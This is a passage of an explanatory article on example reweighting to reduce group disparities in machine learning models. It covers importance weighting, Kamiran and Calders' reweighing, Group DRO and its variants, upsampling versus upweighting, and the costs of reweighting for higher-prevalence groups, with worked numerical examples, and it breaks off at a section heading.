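# Example Reweighting for Reducing Bias in Machine Learning Models

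## What is example reweighting, and what problem does it address?

Example reweighting is a way of training a machine learning model in which some training examples count more than others. A classifier, such as a program that flags abusive comments, learns from examples labelled with the answer it should give. Training adjusts the classifier to fit these labels, and every example normally has the same influence. If one kind of person or situation makes up a small share of the data, the classifier can be accurate overall but inaccurate on those examples. Reweighting gives errors on them more weight during training. Researchers use it to reduce disparities across protected attributes such as sex or race, and the same mathematics applies to problems that don't involve social groups, such as recognising birds against an unusual background.

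The statistical idea behind example reweighting predates deep learning. Kimura and Hino connect it to importance sampling, a technique for estimating averages that goes back at least to 1951, in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024). They credit Shimodaira with introducing the weighted training objective in 2000.

### How ordinary training can neglect a small group

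The ordinary method is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). A loss function ℓ gives each prediction a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, and ERM picks the model f with the lowest average loss over the n training examples, where x is the input and y the label:

$$\hat f_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Averaging the loss equally over training examples makes sense when they are independent draws from the population on which the model will be used, because the average training loss of any fixed model is then an unbiased estimate of its average loss on that population. But this guarantee covers only the average, in which each group is weighted by its size. A group here is a set of examples that share a protected attribute or a combination of label and attribute.

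Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority group, and there are two candidate models. Model A gets 2% of the majority examples and 40% of the minority examples wrong. Model B gets 6% and 10% wrong, respectively.

| Model | Majority errors (of 900) | Minority errors (of 100) | Average error | Error with a weight of 9 on the minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
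| A | 18 | 40 | 5.8% | 21% |
| B | 54 | 10 | 6.4% | 8% |

A has the lower average error, although it is wrong for two in five minority members. Giving each minority example a weight of 9 raises the minority's total weight to 900, equal to the majority's. A's weighted error is then (18 + 9 × 40) / 1,800, or 21%, and B's is (54 + 9 × 10) / 1,800, or 8%. Any minority weight above 1.2 would give B the lower error.

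The weights matter in this example because choosing between the models involves a trade-off, with neither better on both groups. A third model with error rates of 2% and 10% would have the lowest weighted error under any weights. Large networks can often fit every training example, which removes the trade-off during training, so the weights can lose their effect.

### The weighted loss and the importance-weighting identity

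The weighted loss gives each example its own factor:

$$L_w(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

ERM is the case in which every weight is 1. Multiplying all the weights by the same constant scales every model's score equally, so only the ratios between weights affect which model is chosen.

Which ratios are right depends on the population one cares about. Write p_train(x, y) for the probability of an example in the training data and p_target(x, y) for its probability in that population. The importance weight is the second divided by the first, and the training probability then cancels:

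$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[w\,\ell\big] = \sum_{x,y} p_{\text{train}}(x,y)\,\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x,y)}{p_{\text{train}}(x,y)}\,\ell(f(x),y) = \sum_{x,y} p_{\text{target}}(x,y)\,\ell(f(x),y) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\big[\ell\big]$$

For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum. This importance-weighting identity equates the weighted average over the training data with the unweighted average over the target data. If the target differs from the training data only in its mix of groups, each group's weight is its target share divided by its training share. For a target split evenly between the two groups, the majority's weight is 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, and the minority's is 0.5 / 0.1, or 5. The minority's weight is again 9 times the majority's.

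The identity holds only if every group in the target appears in the training data. Where p_train is zero, the ratio is undefined, so *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) assumes that the training data cover the target, which keeps all the weights finite. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that the weighted loss equals the true loss when the training data cover the target. They also prove that when the data do not cover the target and the loss is always positive, the weighted loss is too low for every model, because it omits the part of the target missing from the training data.

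Without the 100 minority examples, model A's weighted error for the half-and-half target would be 1%, against a true figure of 21%, and A would again look better than B. Importance weighting can still work when the training data misses part of the target distribution. In a synthetic test by Fang and colleagues, the training data filled two squares of a two-by-two grid and the target filled all four. Importance weighting performed well with one arrangement of classes and failed completely with another. Success depends on whether the unseen region happens to follow the rule learned elsewhere.

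Even with full coverage, the identity holds only in expectation. In a small sample, a few heavily weighted examples can dominate the sum, and Kimura and Hino describe the plain ratio as unbiased but numerically unstable. One remedy is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1. For example, a power of one half turns a ratio of 9 into 3. This makes the sum more stable but loses some of the correction.

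### Three ways of rebalancing

Upweighting multiplies the loss of each minority example by 9. Upsampling leaves the loss unchanged but draws minority examples more often during training. It picks each group with equal probability, then picks a random example from that group, so any given minority example is drawn nine times as often as any given majority example. Subsetting removes 800 majority examples at random, once, before training begins, leaving 100 examples in each group.

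*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) notes in its definitions that upweighting and upsampling have the same effect in expectation. Subsetting is meant to achieve the same balance with far less data, here 200 examples instead of 1,000. The names vary across papers. Some authors call subsetting "subsampling" or "downsampling", and some use "reweighting" only for what is called upsampling here.

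All three can balance classes (the values of the label) instead of groups, which requires no group labels (annotations of which group each example belongs to). Balancing classes does not necessarily balance groups. Subsetting can make matters worse when a small group is in the larger class, because cutting that class down also shrinks the small group (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024, *The Group Robustness is in the Details*).

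### Where disparities come from

A gap like model A's can arise in different ways, and weights do not help equally with all of them.

The simplest cause is having too few examples of a group. Barriere (2024), in *Fantastic Biases (What are They) and Where to Find Them*, classifies this as coverage bias, a form of selection bias in which the data represent some groups inadequately. A model can learn little about a group from a few examples. Giving those examples more weight increases their influence on training, but it adds no information about the rest of the group.

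A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but is unreliable outside it. It can harm people even when their group is well represented in the data. According to Hill and colleagues, men make up 42% of the training images in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, but only 2% of those men are blond. A model that predicts hair colour can therefore do well on average by treating "male" as evidence of "not blond", but it will fail on blond men. Collecting more photographs of men at random would leave the correlation in place. Giving more weight to blond men weakens it, because the shortcut's errors on them then add more to the training loss than the shortcut removes elsewhere.

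Reweighting can reinforce biased labels. According to work that Barriere cites, judgments of hate speech and social acceptability vary with the annotator's demographics. If annotators tend to mark harmless comments about some minority as toxic, giving those comments more weight makes the model more likely to learn the same mistake. The test labels usually come from the same annotators, so accuracy measured against them will not reveal the problem.

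### Measures of disparity

Most work on reweighting reports worst-group accuracy, which is a model's lowest accuracy on any group. In the example above, it is 60% for model A and 90% for model B.

The fairness literature mostly compares rates between groups instead. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, set out the main definitions, with Ŷ for the prediction, Y for the true outcome and A for the protected attribute. Demographic parity asks that the model make positive decisions at the same rate in each group:

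$$\Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0) = \Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1)$$

Under the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a group's selection rate may be as low as 80% of the highest group's, so *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) treats demographic parity as the stricter standard. Hardt and colleagues repeat two objections to the definition. A lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the percentages matched. And if the actual outcome rates differ between groups, even a perfect predictor would violate it.

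Equalised odds, their alternative, compares only people with the same true outcome:

$$\Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0, Y = y) = \Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1, Y = y), \quad y \in \{0, 1\}$$

Equalized odds requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups. False negative rate parity requires only equal false negative rates. In lending, where a positive outcome means repayment, this means the lender wrongly refuses the same share of creditworthy people in each group. This is the same condition as equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues state in terms of true positive rates, because a group's true positive and false negative rates add up to one.

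When each group combines a label with an attribute, high worst-group accuracy implies approximately equalised odds, because each group's accuracy is a true positive or true negative rate. If worst-group accuracy is 90%, all of these rates are between 90% and 100%, so they differ by at most ten percentage points between groups. Equalised odds does not imply high worst-group accuracy, however. A model that predicts the same label for everyone satisfies equalised odds perfectly but has a worst-group accuracy of zero.

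### The four common test datasets

Much of the evidence on reweighting comes from four datasets. Hill and colleagues list the group sizes below. The accuracies are from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, in which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained standard image and language networks with ERM on three of the four datasets.

| Dataset | Label to predict | Attribute | Training examples | Smallest group | ERM test accuracy, average / worst group |
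|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 4,795 | Waterbirds on land: 56 | 97.3% / 60.0% |
| CelebA | Blond or not | Male or female | 162,770 | Blond men: 1,387 | 94.8% / 41.1% |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Mentions an identity or not | 269,038 | Toxic, no identity: 12,731 | – |
| MultiNLI | Entailment, contradiction or neither | Negation word or none | 206,175 | Entailment with negation: 1,521 | 82.5% / 65.7% |

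On CelebA, the model classified almost 95% of examples correctly overall, but less than half of those in its worst group. All three models classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly even in their worst groups, so the failure appeared only on new examples.

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of one set of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. In the training set, they put 95% of waterbirds on water backgrounds and 95% of landbirds on land backgrounds. In the validation and test sets, they split each kind evenly between the two backgrounds. They caution that this makes tuning easier than in practice, where the validation data would usually have the same skew as the training data. Some bird labels are wrong, and researchers generally leave them uncorrected so that results stay comparable.

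Each example in MultiNLI is a pair of sentences, and the model must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The people who wrote the contradictions often used words such as "never" or "nothing", so a model can learn to predict a contradiction from those words alone. Class balancing would not correct this, because the three classes are already equal in size.

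CivilComments comes from a comment-hosting platform that closed in 2017. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) reports that at least ten people rated each of about two million comments. Roughly 8% of the comments count as toxic, and about 450,000 are also tagged with the identities they mention. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark collection, turned the tagged comments into a test with eight overlapping identities, including female, Muslim and Black. It splits the comments mentioning each identity into toxic and non-toxic, which makes 16 groups, and scores a model by its lowest true positive or true negative rate across them. Many later papers merge the identities into a single attribute and have only four groups, as in the table. Worst-group figures from the two versions are not comparable, and LaBonte and colleagues list users of each. *Fair and Calibrated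 Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) uses a third version, with groups based on the label and the first identity mentioned.

In the four-group version, the group that raises the fairness concern is harmless comments that mention an identity, which make up a third of the training data. They are hard to classify because comments that mention an identity are toxic 16% of the time, compared with 8% for other comments, so the mention alone looks like evidence of toxicity.

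### Two meanings of "unsupervised"

In this literature "unsupervised" can mean that the data have no group labels, or that they have no label to predict.

In the first sense, the task is still ordinary classification. Each comment has a toxicity label, but nobody has recorded whom it mentions. LaBonte and colleagues write that such records are often missing because of cost, privacy and fairness concerns. Kimura and Hino present a formal version from Lahoti and colleagues. Every example belongs to a protected group that the developer cannot observe, and the aim is still to minimise the loss of the worst-off group. The developer must then base the weights on something observable, such as how badly the model does on each example.

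In the second sense, there is no correct answer to compare the model's output with. A generative model of faces, for instance, trains on images alone. Weights can still multiply its training loss, but accuracy is undefined, and so are groups like "blond men" if blondness was the label. The importance weighted autoencoder, a generative model in Kimura and Hino's survey, is a different technique despite its similar name. Its weights apply to samples of the model's hidden variables and don't change the balance of training examples.

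A dataset may have one kind of label without the other. For example, the images used to train a face generator may all be labeled by sex but have no target label to predict, while the comments used to train a toxicity classifier may all be labeled for toxicity but not for identity.

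## How are weights set when group labels are known?

When every training example has a group label, a developer can compute the weights before training starts by counting examples. Other methods adjust the weights during training, using the model's loss on each group or its confidence on each example.

### Weights from pairs of group and label

The best-known counting formula is reweighing, which Kamiran and Calders (2011) describe in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. They wanted to train fair models on records of past discrimination. In one of their scenarios, an employment bureau wants a model to match candidates with jobs, but the companies in its records favoured white men for board-level posts. An accurate model would copy that preference. Hiding the protected attribute may not help, because other inputs correlate with it. For example, a decision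 tree trained on US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year predicted a high income more often for men than for women. The gap was 16.5 percentage points when the tree could use sex as an input and 16.7 points when it could not.

Reweighing divides the frequency one would expect for each pair of group s and label c, if the two were independent, by the frequency in the data:

$$w(s,c) = \frac{P(s)\,P(c)}{P(s,c)} = \frac{n_s\, n_c}{n\; n_{s,c}}$$

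Here n is the number of examples, n_s the number in group s, n_c the number with label c, and n_{s,c} the number with both.

Suppose 40 women and 60 men apply for jobs, and the employer hires 10 of the women and 30 of the men. The overall hiring rate is 40%, so if hiring were independent of sex, the employer would have hired 16 women and 24 men. Each hired woman gets a weight of 16/10, or 1.6, and each rejected woman 24/30, or 0.8. Each hired man gets 24/30, or 0.8, and each rejected man 36/30, or 1.2. After weighting, the hired women count as 16 people out of 40 and the hired men as 24 out of 60, so both hiring rates are 40%.

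The same holds for any counts. The total weight of a pair is n_s n_c / n, so label c makes up the same share, n_c / n, of every group. Group sizes and the overall hiring rate do not change. Kamiran and Calders wanted to keep the overall rate because favourable outcomes, such as bank loans or university places, are often limited.

Reweighing's importance weights target a population with the same numbers of women, men and hires as the original data, but no link between sex and hiring. The weights do not change the characteristics of the people within each combination of sex and hiring outcome. If the hired men have more experience than the hired women, a model can still learn to favour experience, and will then favour men. Reweighing can therefore narrow the gap in positive predictions between men and women without closing it.

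Hu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Fair Classifier Generalization through Adaptive Priority Reweighing*, tested reweighing on the same Adult census data. With logistic regression, it cut the gap in positive prediction rates from 16.3 to 8.0 points, and accuracy fell from 84.5% to 83.4%. But the gap in true positive rates, the measure for equal opportunity, grew from 9.1 to 15.0 points. The formula is designed for demographic parity. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, point out that people also use it to reduce gaps in error rates, which can harm a group with a higher base rate because the formula still pushes toward demographic parity.

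Reweighing is a standard function in AIF360, IBM's fairness toolkit. For learning algorithms that cannot accept weights, Kamiran and Calders resample each pair to its expected size instead. In the hiring example, that means drawing 16 hired women from the original 10, with repeats, and keeping 24 of the 30 rejected women.

### Weights from group size

Inverse-frequency weighting gives each example a weight proportional to one over its group's share of the data, so all groups have the same total weight. The weights depend on how the groups are defined. In the hiring example, the groups could be the two sexes or the four combinations of sex and outcome. The table scales the weights so that they add up to 100.

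| | Unweighted | Reweighing | Inverse frequency, two sexes | Inverse frequency, four pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a hired woman | 1 | 1.6 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Weight of a rejected woman | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| Weight of a hired man | 1 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Weight of a rejected man | 1 | 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Women's hiring rate | 25% | 40% | 25% | 50% |
| Men's hiring rate | 50% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
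| Women's share of total weight | 40% | 40% | 50% | 50% |

Balancing the four combinations of sex and hiring outcome removes the difference in hiring rates, which balancing the two sexes alone does not. It also raises the overall hiring rate in the weighted data from 40% to 50%, so a model trained with these weights will tend to recommend more people.

Write L_{s,c} for the model's average loss on a pair and m for the number of pairs. Training then minimises one of these sums:

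$$\text{ERM: } \sum_{s,c} P(s,c)\,L_{s,c} \qquad \text{Reweighing: } \sum_{s,c} P(s)P(c)\,L_{s,c} \qquad \text{Inverse frequency: } \frac{1}{m}\sum_{s,c} L_{s,c}$$

Reweighing corrects for a link between group and label, but it doesn't give a group more weight for being small. If an employer hires 4 of 10 women and 396 of 990 men, both hiring rates are 40% and every weight is 1, so the women contribute 1% of the total weight. Inverse-frequency weights for the two sexes would make each woman count 99 times as much as each man.

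### Group DRO: weights from loss

Counting shows which groups are small, but not which ones the model finds hard. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) sets the weights from the losses themselves. Researchers had used versions of it before Sagawa and colleagues applied it to large neural networks in 2019. It looks for the model whose worst group does best:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta) = \min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_g q_g\, L_g(\theta)$$

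Here θ are the model's parameters, L_g is its average loss on group g, and q is a set of non-negative group weights that sum to 1. The two sides are equal because a weighted average is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss.

Moving all the weight to the worst group at every step would make training unstable, because the worst group can keep changing. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues shifts it gradually. After setting initial weights, which can be equal, it repeats these steps:

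1. Pick a group at random, with equal probability for each, and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η_q ℓ), where ℓ is the loss on the example and η_q sets how fast the weights move.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
4. Update the model by gradient descent, with the step multiplied by the group's weight: θ ← θ − η_θ q_g ∇ℓ.

In practice the algorithm uses small batches of examples. Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025), in *CTC-DRO*, write the weight update for all groups at once:

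$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \exp(\eta_q L_g)}{\sum_h q_h \exp(\eta_q L_h)}$$

Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5, their losses are 1.0 and 0.2, and η_q is 0.5. Each update multiplies the ratio of the first group's weight to the second's by exp(0.5 × 0.8), or about 1.49. The first group's weight rises to 0.60 after one update and 0.69 after two. If the losses never changed, it would reach 0.98 after ten. In real training, the extra weight should lower the first group's loss, which slows the shift or moves weight back to the second group.

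This update does not use group size. If the larger group has the higher loss, it gains weight. A small group that the model already handles well loses weight, whereas inverse-frequency weighting would keep its weight high throughout training.

The method adds less than 5% to training time. Sagawa and colleagues prove that for convex losses, where gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, the expected gap between the model's worst-group loss and the best possible one shrinks at a rate of one over the square root of the number of steps. The proof does not apply to neural networks, because their losses are not convex.

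### What Group DRO achieved

Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM and Group DRO under weak and strong regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. The strong versions were a much larger ℓ2 penalty on the size of the parameters and early stopping, which ends training after a few passes through the data. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new examples.

| Regularisation | Dataset | ERM | Group DRO |
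|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Standard | CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | Waterbirds | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | CelebA | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, Group DRO helped on Waterbirds but hardly at all on the other two datasets, because networks that fit almost every training example leave little loss to reweight. With strong regularisation, it gained between 12 and 79 points over ERM. The largest gaps overstate its benefit, since the same settings made ERM much worse than usual on the two image datasets.

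Comparing the methods is fairer when each is tuned separately. Sagawa and colleagues did this and also included inverse-frequency weighting over pairs of label and attribute, which they implemented by sampling each group equally often. Average accuracy is in brackets.

| Dataset | ERM | Inverse frequency | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
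| CelebA | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

Inverse-frequency weighting alone achieved more than 85% of Group DRO's gain on the two image datasets, but it did slightly worse than ERM on MultiNLI. Sampling MultiNLI's six groups equally draws each example in the smallest group about 23 times as often as ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues think this overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. Group DRO would have moved weight away from the rare group once its loss fell.

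For convex losses, some set of fixed group weights always gives the same solution as Group DRO, but computing those weights is as hard as solving the Group DRO problem itself. For non-convex losses, such weights may not exist. Suppose three models have losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) on two groups. Group DRO selects the third because it has the lowest worst-group loss. But for any weights that add up to 1, the third has a weighted loss of 0.6 and one of the first two has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, so minimizing the weighted loss never selects the third.

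Group size still matters because a model generalises less well to groups with few training examples. In the Waterbirds model with a strong ℓ2 penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on new examples than on training examples for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss before finding the worst group, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. With C at 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of a group of 56 examples and 0.04 to that of a group of 3,000. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. Setting C too high favoured the small groups at the expense of the large ones.

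The group labels need not be perfect. In another test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the label for "male" with one for "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9% with these labels, 86.7% with the correct labels, and 37.8% for ERM.

### When a high loss is misleading

Group DRO gives more weight to groups with higher loss, so it works well only if a high loss means the model could do better. Bartelds and colleagues found that this was not the case when they trained speech recognition models on several languages, with each language as a group. Their loss tends to be higher for longer recordings, and many of the Spanish recordings were long. Group DRO therefore gave Spanish more weight, although the models already performed better on it than on most other languages.

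Some groups are also harder to predict however long training lasts. If one group always has the highest loss, the exponential update keeps raising its weight until the others have almost none. Bartelds and colleagues slow this down by dividing the loss in the exponent by the group's current weight plus a constant α:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \exp\!\big(\eta_q L_g/(q_g+\alpha)\big)}{\sum_h q_h \exp\!\big(\eta_q L_h/(q_h+\alpha)\big)}$$

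A group that already has a large weight now gains less additional weight from the same loss. The method also computes each group's loss on batches with about the same total length of audio. Together, the two changes lowered the error rate of the worst-served language in all five sets of languages tested, by up to 47.1%.

Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, weight groups by excess loss instead of loss. A group's excess loss is the difference between its current loss and the lowest loss achievable for that group. They group hospital patients by the combination of tests they have had, and a patient with fewer tests may be harder for any model to predict. Suppose group X has a loss of 0.9 and could at best reach 0.85, while group Y has a loss of 0.5 and could reach 0.2. Group DRO would move weight to X because its loss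 is higher, but X's excess loss is only 0.05. Y's is 0.3, so their method moves weight to Y.

The lowest achievable loss for each group is unknown, so Konti and colleagues estimate it by training separate models on each group and testing them on held-out patients. If the estimate is too high, it understates the group's excess loss, and the group gets too little weight. They therefore lower each estimate by a margin that is larger for groups with fewer patients. On medical datasets, their method reduced worst-group loss by up to 79% compared with earlier methods. Part of this reduction may come from another component, which shares information between groups with different tests.

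*STaR-DRO* (2026) makes a simpler adjustment, dividing each group's loss by the average group loss in the current batch. This stops the high losses common early in training from dominating the weights later. It does not solve the problem of inherently hard groups, because dividing every loss by the same number leaves the order of the losses unchanged.

Group DRO also needs a loss that averages over individual examples. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025), a paper on outlining the heart in medical scans, reports that training was unstable with Dice loss, a measure of overlap computed over a whole batch. The researchers dropped it and used only cross-entropy loss, which they could compute for each sample.

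### Upsampling or upweighting

Upsampling and upweighting have the same effect in expectation, but large models train by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model after each small, random batch. An, Ying and Zhu (2020) show in *Why Resampling Outperforms Reweighting for Correcting Sampling Bias with Stochastic Gradients* that these updates can vary much more with upweighting than with upsampling.

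Take the earlier example of 900 majority and 100 minority examples, with a target split evenly between the two groups. With one example per step, upsampling draws from each group about half the time, and every example has a weight of 1. Upweighting draws a majority example nine times out of ten, with a weight of 0.56, and a minority example one time in ten, with a weight of 5. For a single parameter, let g_i be the gradient on group i, a_i the group's target share and f_i its share of the training data. The average gradient is ḡ = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ with both methods, but the variances differ:

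$$\text{Upsampling: } \sum_i a_i\, g_i^2 - \bar g^2 \qquad\qquad \text{Upweighting: } \sum_i \frac{a_i^2}{f_i}\, g_i^2 - \bar g^2$$

If the two groups have gradients of 1 and −1, the variance is 1 with upsampling and 2.8 with upweighting. Upsampling has the higher variance only if the majority's gradient is more than three times the minority's in magnitude.

An and colleagues show how upweighting can fail, using a model with one parameter and two local minima, at −1 and 1. The second group makes up 60% of the population, which makes 1 the better minimum, but only 10% of the data. Near 1, only examples from the second group move the parameter. Upweighting gives each of these examples a weight of 6. At a learning rate of 0.5, the step is three times the distance to the minimum, so the parameter lands on the other side, twice as far away. After a few such steps it moves to −1 and stays there.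 With upsampling, each example has a weight of 1, and each step halves the distance to the minimum at 1.

Their stability conditions for this example simplify to a limit on the learning rate. Upsampling is stable around the better minimum at rates up to 2, but upweighting only up to 2f₂/a₂, which is 0.33 here and falls as the group's share of the data shrinks. A lower learning rate avoids the overshooting, but in a second example An and colleagues found that upweighting could still drift to the worse minimum at a rate of 0.12.

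They also compared the methods on real data, balancing classes or ranges of outcomes rather than social groups. In one test, a small network predicted which bank customers would open a deposit account. The data included 4,640 customers who did and 36,548 who did not. The area under the ROC curve (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) was 0.928 with ordinary training, 0.931 with upweighting and 0.952 with upsampling. In a test on house prices, upsampling reduced the average squared error by 23%, and upweighting by 10% to 13%. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) contains a similar argument about variance for imbalanced classes.

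Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, studied models trained on many languages, where a few languages have most of the data. They prove that upsampling and upweighting are equivalent when each update uses the full dataset, but not under stochastic gradient descent. There, upsampling's lower variance speeds up learning but makes the model more likely to overfit the rare languages. They therefore upsample those languages heavily at first and less as training goes on.

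### Different weights within a group

The methods so far give the same weight to every example in a group, or to every example with the same group and label. Kamiran and Calders also tried preferential sampling, which treats these examples differently. It first trains a model to score the examples, then duplicates or removes those closest to the decision boundary, the score at which the prediction changes. They reasoned that discrimination was most likely to have decided the borderline cases. On the census data, a decision tree's gap in positive predictions fell from 16.5 to 3.3 points, and its accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. They found preferential sampling more effective than reweighing.

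Hu and colleagues have a different reason for favouring borderline examples. A model can be fair on its training data while many examples lie just on one side of the boundary, and a small difference between the training and test data then changes their predictions. Their method, adaptive priority reweighing, starts from the expected-over-observed ratio but, for demographic parity, uses the model's predictions in place of the labels. After each round of training, it multiplies the weight of each pair of group and label by

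$$\frac{n_{\hat y}\, n_a + \alpha}{n\, n_{\hat y,a} + \alpha}$$

where n_ŷ is the number of examples with that prediction, n_a the number in that group, n_{ŷ,a} the number with both, and α a constant that keeps the changes small. If the model gives one group too few positive predictions, that group's positively labelled examples gain weight in the next round. For equalised odds and equal opportunity, the counts include only correct predictions.

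The method then divides each pair's weight among its examples in proportion to exp(−η|h(x) − 0.5|), where h(x) is the model's score between 0 and 1. For equal opportunity on the Adult data, values of η around 1.2 worked best. With η at 1.2, an example with a score of 0.55 gets about 1.6 times the weight of one with a score of 0.95. The ratio is at most about 1.8 at this setting, so the method favours borderline examples only mildly. Hu and colleagues found that raising η too far reduced both accuracy and fairness.

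The table shows the gaps measured on test data, in percentage points. Label bias correction, an earlier method, also updates its weights repeatedly but gives every example in a pair the same weight. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, UTKFace contains photographs of faces, and MOJI contains text labelled for emotion.

| Dataset and measure | No reweighting | Reweighing | Label bias correction | Adaptive priority |
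|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, equal opportunity | 9.13 | 15.01 | 1.19 | 0.08 |
| COMPAS, equal opportunity | 23.92 | 15.70 | 2.81 | 0.06 |
| Adult, demographic parity | 16.33 | 8.04 | 1.01 | 0.14 |
| COMPAS, demographic parity | 20.45 | 15.77 | 1.27 | 1.15 |
| UTKFace, equalised odds | 9.12 | 8.06 | 6.03 | 5.88 |
| MOJI, equalised odds | 28.56 | 18.03 | 8.89 | 8.02 |

Most of the improvement over plain reweighing seems to come from updating the weights repeatedly, since label bias correction achieves most of it without favouring borderline examples. The remaining improvement is within the reported margins of error on UTKFace and MOJI. It is clearest for equal opportunity on Adult, where the gap grew from 0.01 points on the training data to 1.19 on the test data with label bias correction, but only from 0.02 to 0.08 with adaptive priority reweighing. Accuracy with adaptive priority reweighing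 was 84.3%, compared with 84.5% without reweighting.

Equalised odds was harder to achieve. On the Adult dataset, the method reduced the equalised odds gap from 9.1 to 0.9 points, but accuracy fell to 81.5%. Hu and colleagues say that favouring borderline examples helps only when a model is already fair on its training data, and even then none of the methods they compared did especially well on equalised odds.

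A developer can also learn the weights by trial instead of using a formula. *Enhancing Fairness through Reweighting* (Zhao, Broelemann and colleagues, 2024) does this for a fairness rule called sufficiency, under which people who receive the same prediction must have the same average outcome in every group. Zhao and colleagues cite a healthcare algorithm that broke the rule, in which Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Their method uses an inner loop to train a model on the weighted data and an outer loop to measure how far the model is from satisfying the rule and adjust the weights. To keep the computation manageable, they restrict each weight to 0 or 1, so the method chooses which examples to keep. When the groups have different base rates, no model can satisfy both sufficiency and demographic parity, so weights learned for one rule will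 not achieve the other.

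## Which group bears the cost of reweighting?

Reweighing equalises the share of positive labels across groups, so it lowers the weight of positive examples in the group with the larger share. A model trained with those weights will miss more of that group's true cases. Ionescu and colleagues used simulated data to measure this harm and find out which group it affects.

### A simulation with accurate labels

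They simulated two groups of people with a yes-or-no outcome, such as an illness, that depended on group membership and three other variables. Prevalence, the share of a group with the outcome, was always about 10% in group B and was about 7%, 10% or 13.5% in group A. Group A made up 20% or 50% of the population, which gave six conditions. Each dataset had 10,000 people, 7,000 for training and 3,000 for testing, and every label was accurate. In each condition they trained six classifiers, both with and without reweighing. The classifiers were two versions of logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network. They repeated the simulation 3,000 times.

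Reweighing changed almost nothing when the groups had the same prevalence. When group A was a minority with a lower prevalence, it benefited. With logistic regression, its false negative rate fell by 11.2 points, while the majority's rose by 2.0 points. The results were worse for group A when it was a minority with a higher prevalence.

| Logistic regression, group A a 20% minority with 13.5% prevalence | Without reweighing | With reweighing |
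|---|---|---|
| Minority's positive predictions | 12.6% | 11.1% |
| Majority's positive predictions | 8.5% | 9.0% |
| Minority's false negative rate | 30.7% | 36.8% |
| Majority's false negative rate | 41.0% | 38.9% |
| Gap in false negative rates | 10.3 points | 2.1 points |

The gap narrowed by 8.2 points, but 6.1 of those points (74%) came from a rise in the minority's rate. The model missed about 82 more cases per 10,000 minority members. The higher-prevalence group's losses accounted for 42% of the narrowing when the groups were equal in size and 15% when it was the majority.

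Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points. In a population of 10,000 with this mix, the model would miss about 16 more cases among the 2,000 minority members and about 17 fewer among the 8,000 others.

After reweighing, the minority's false negative rate rose by 3.9 to 6.2 points with all six classifiers. Reweighing turned the decision tree's gap of only 0.3 points into one of 4.3 points in the opposite direction.

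### Why a small group loses more

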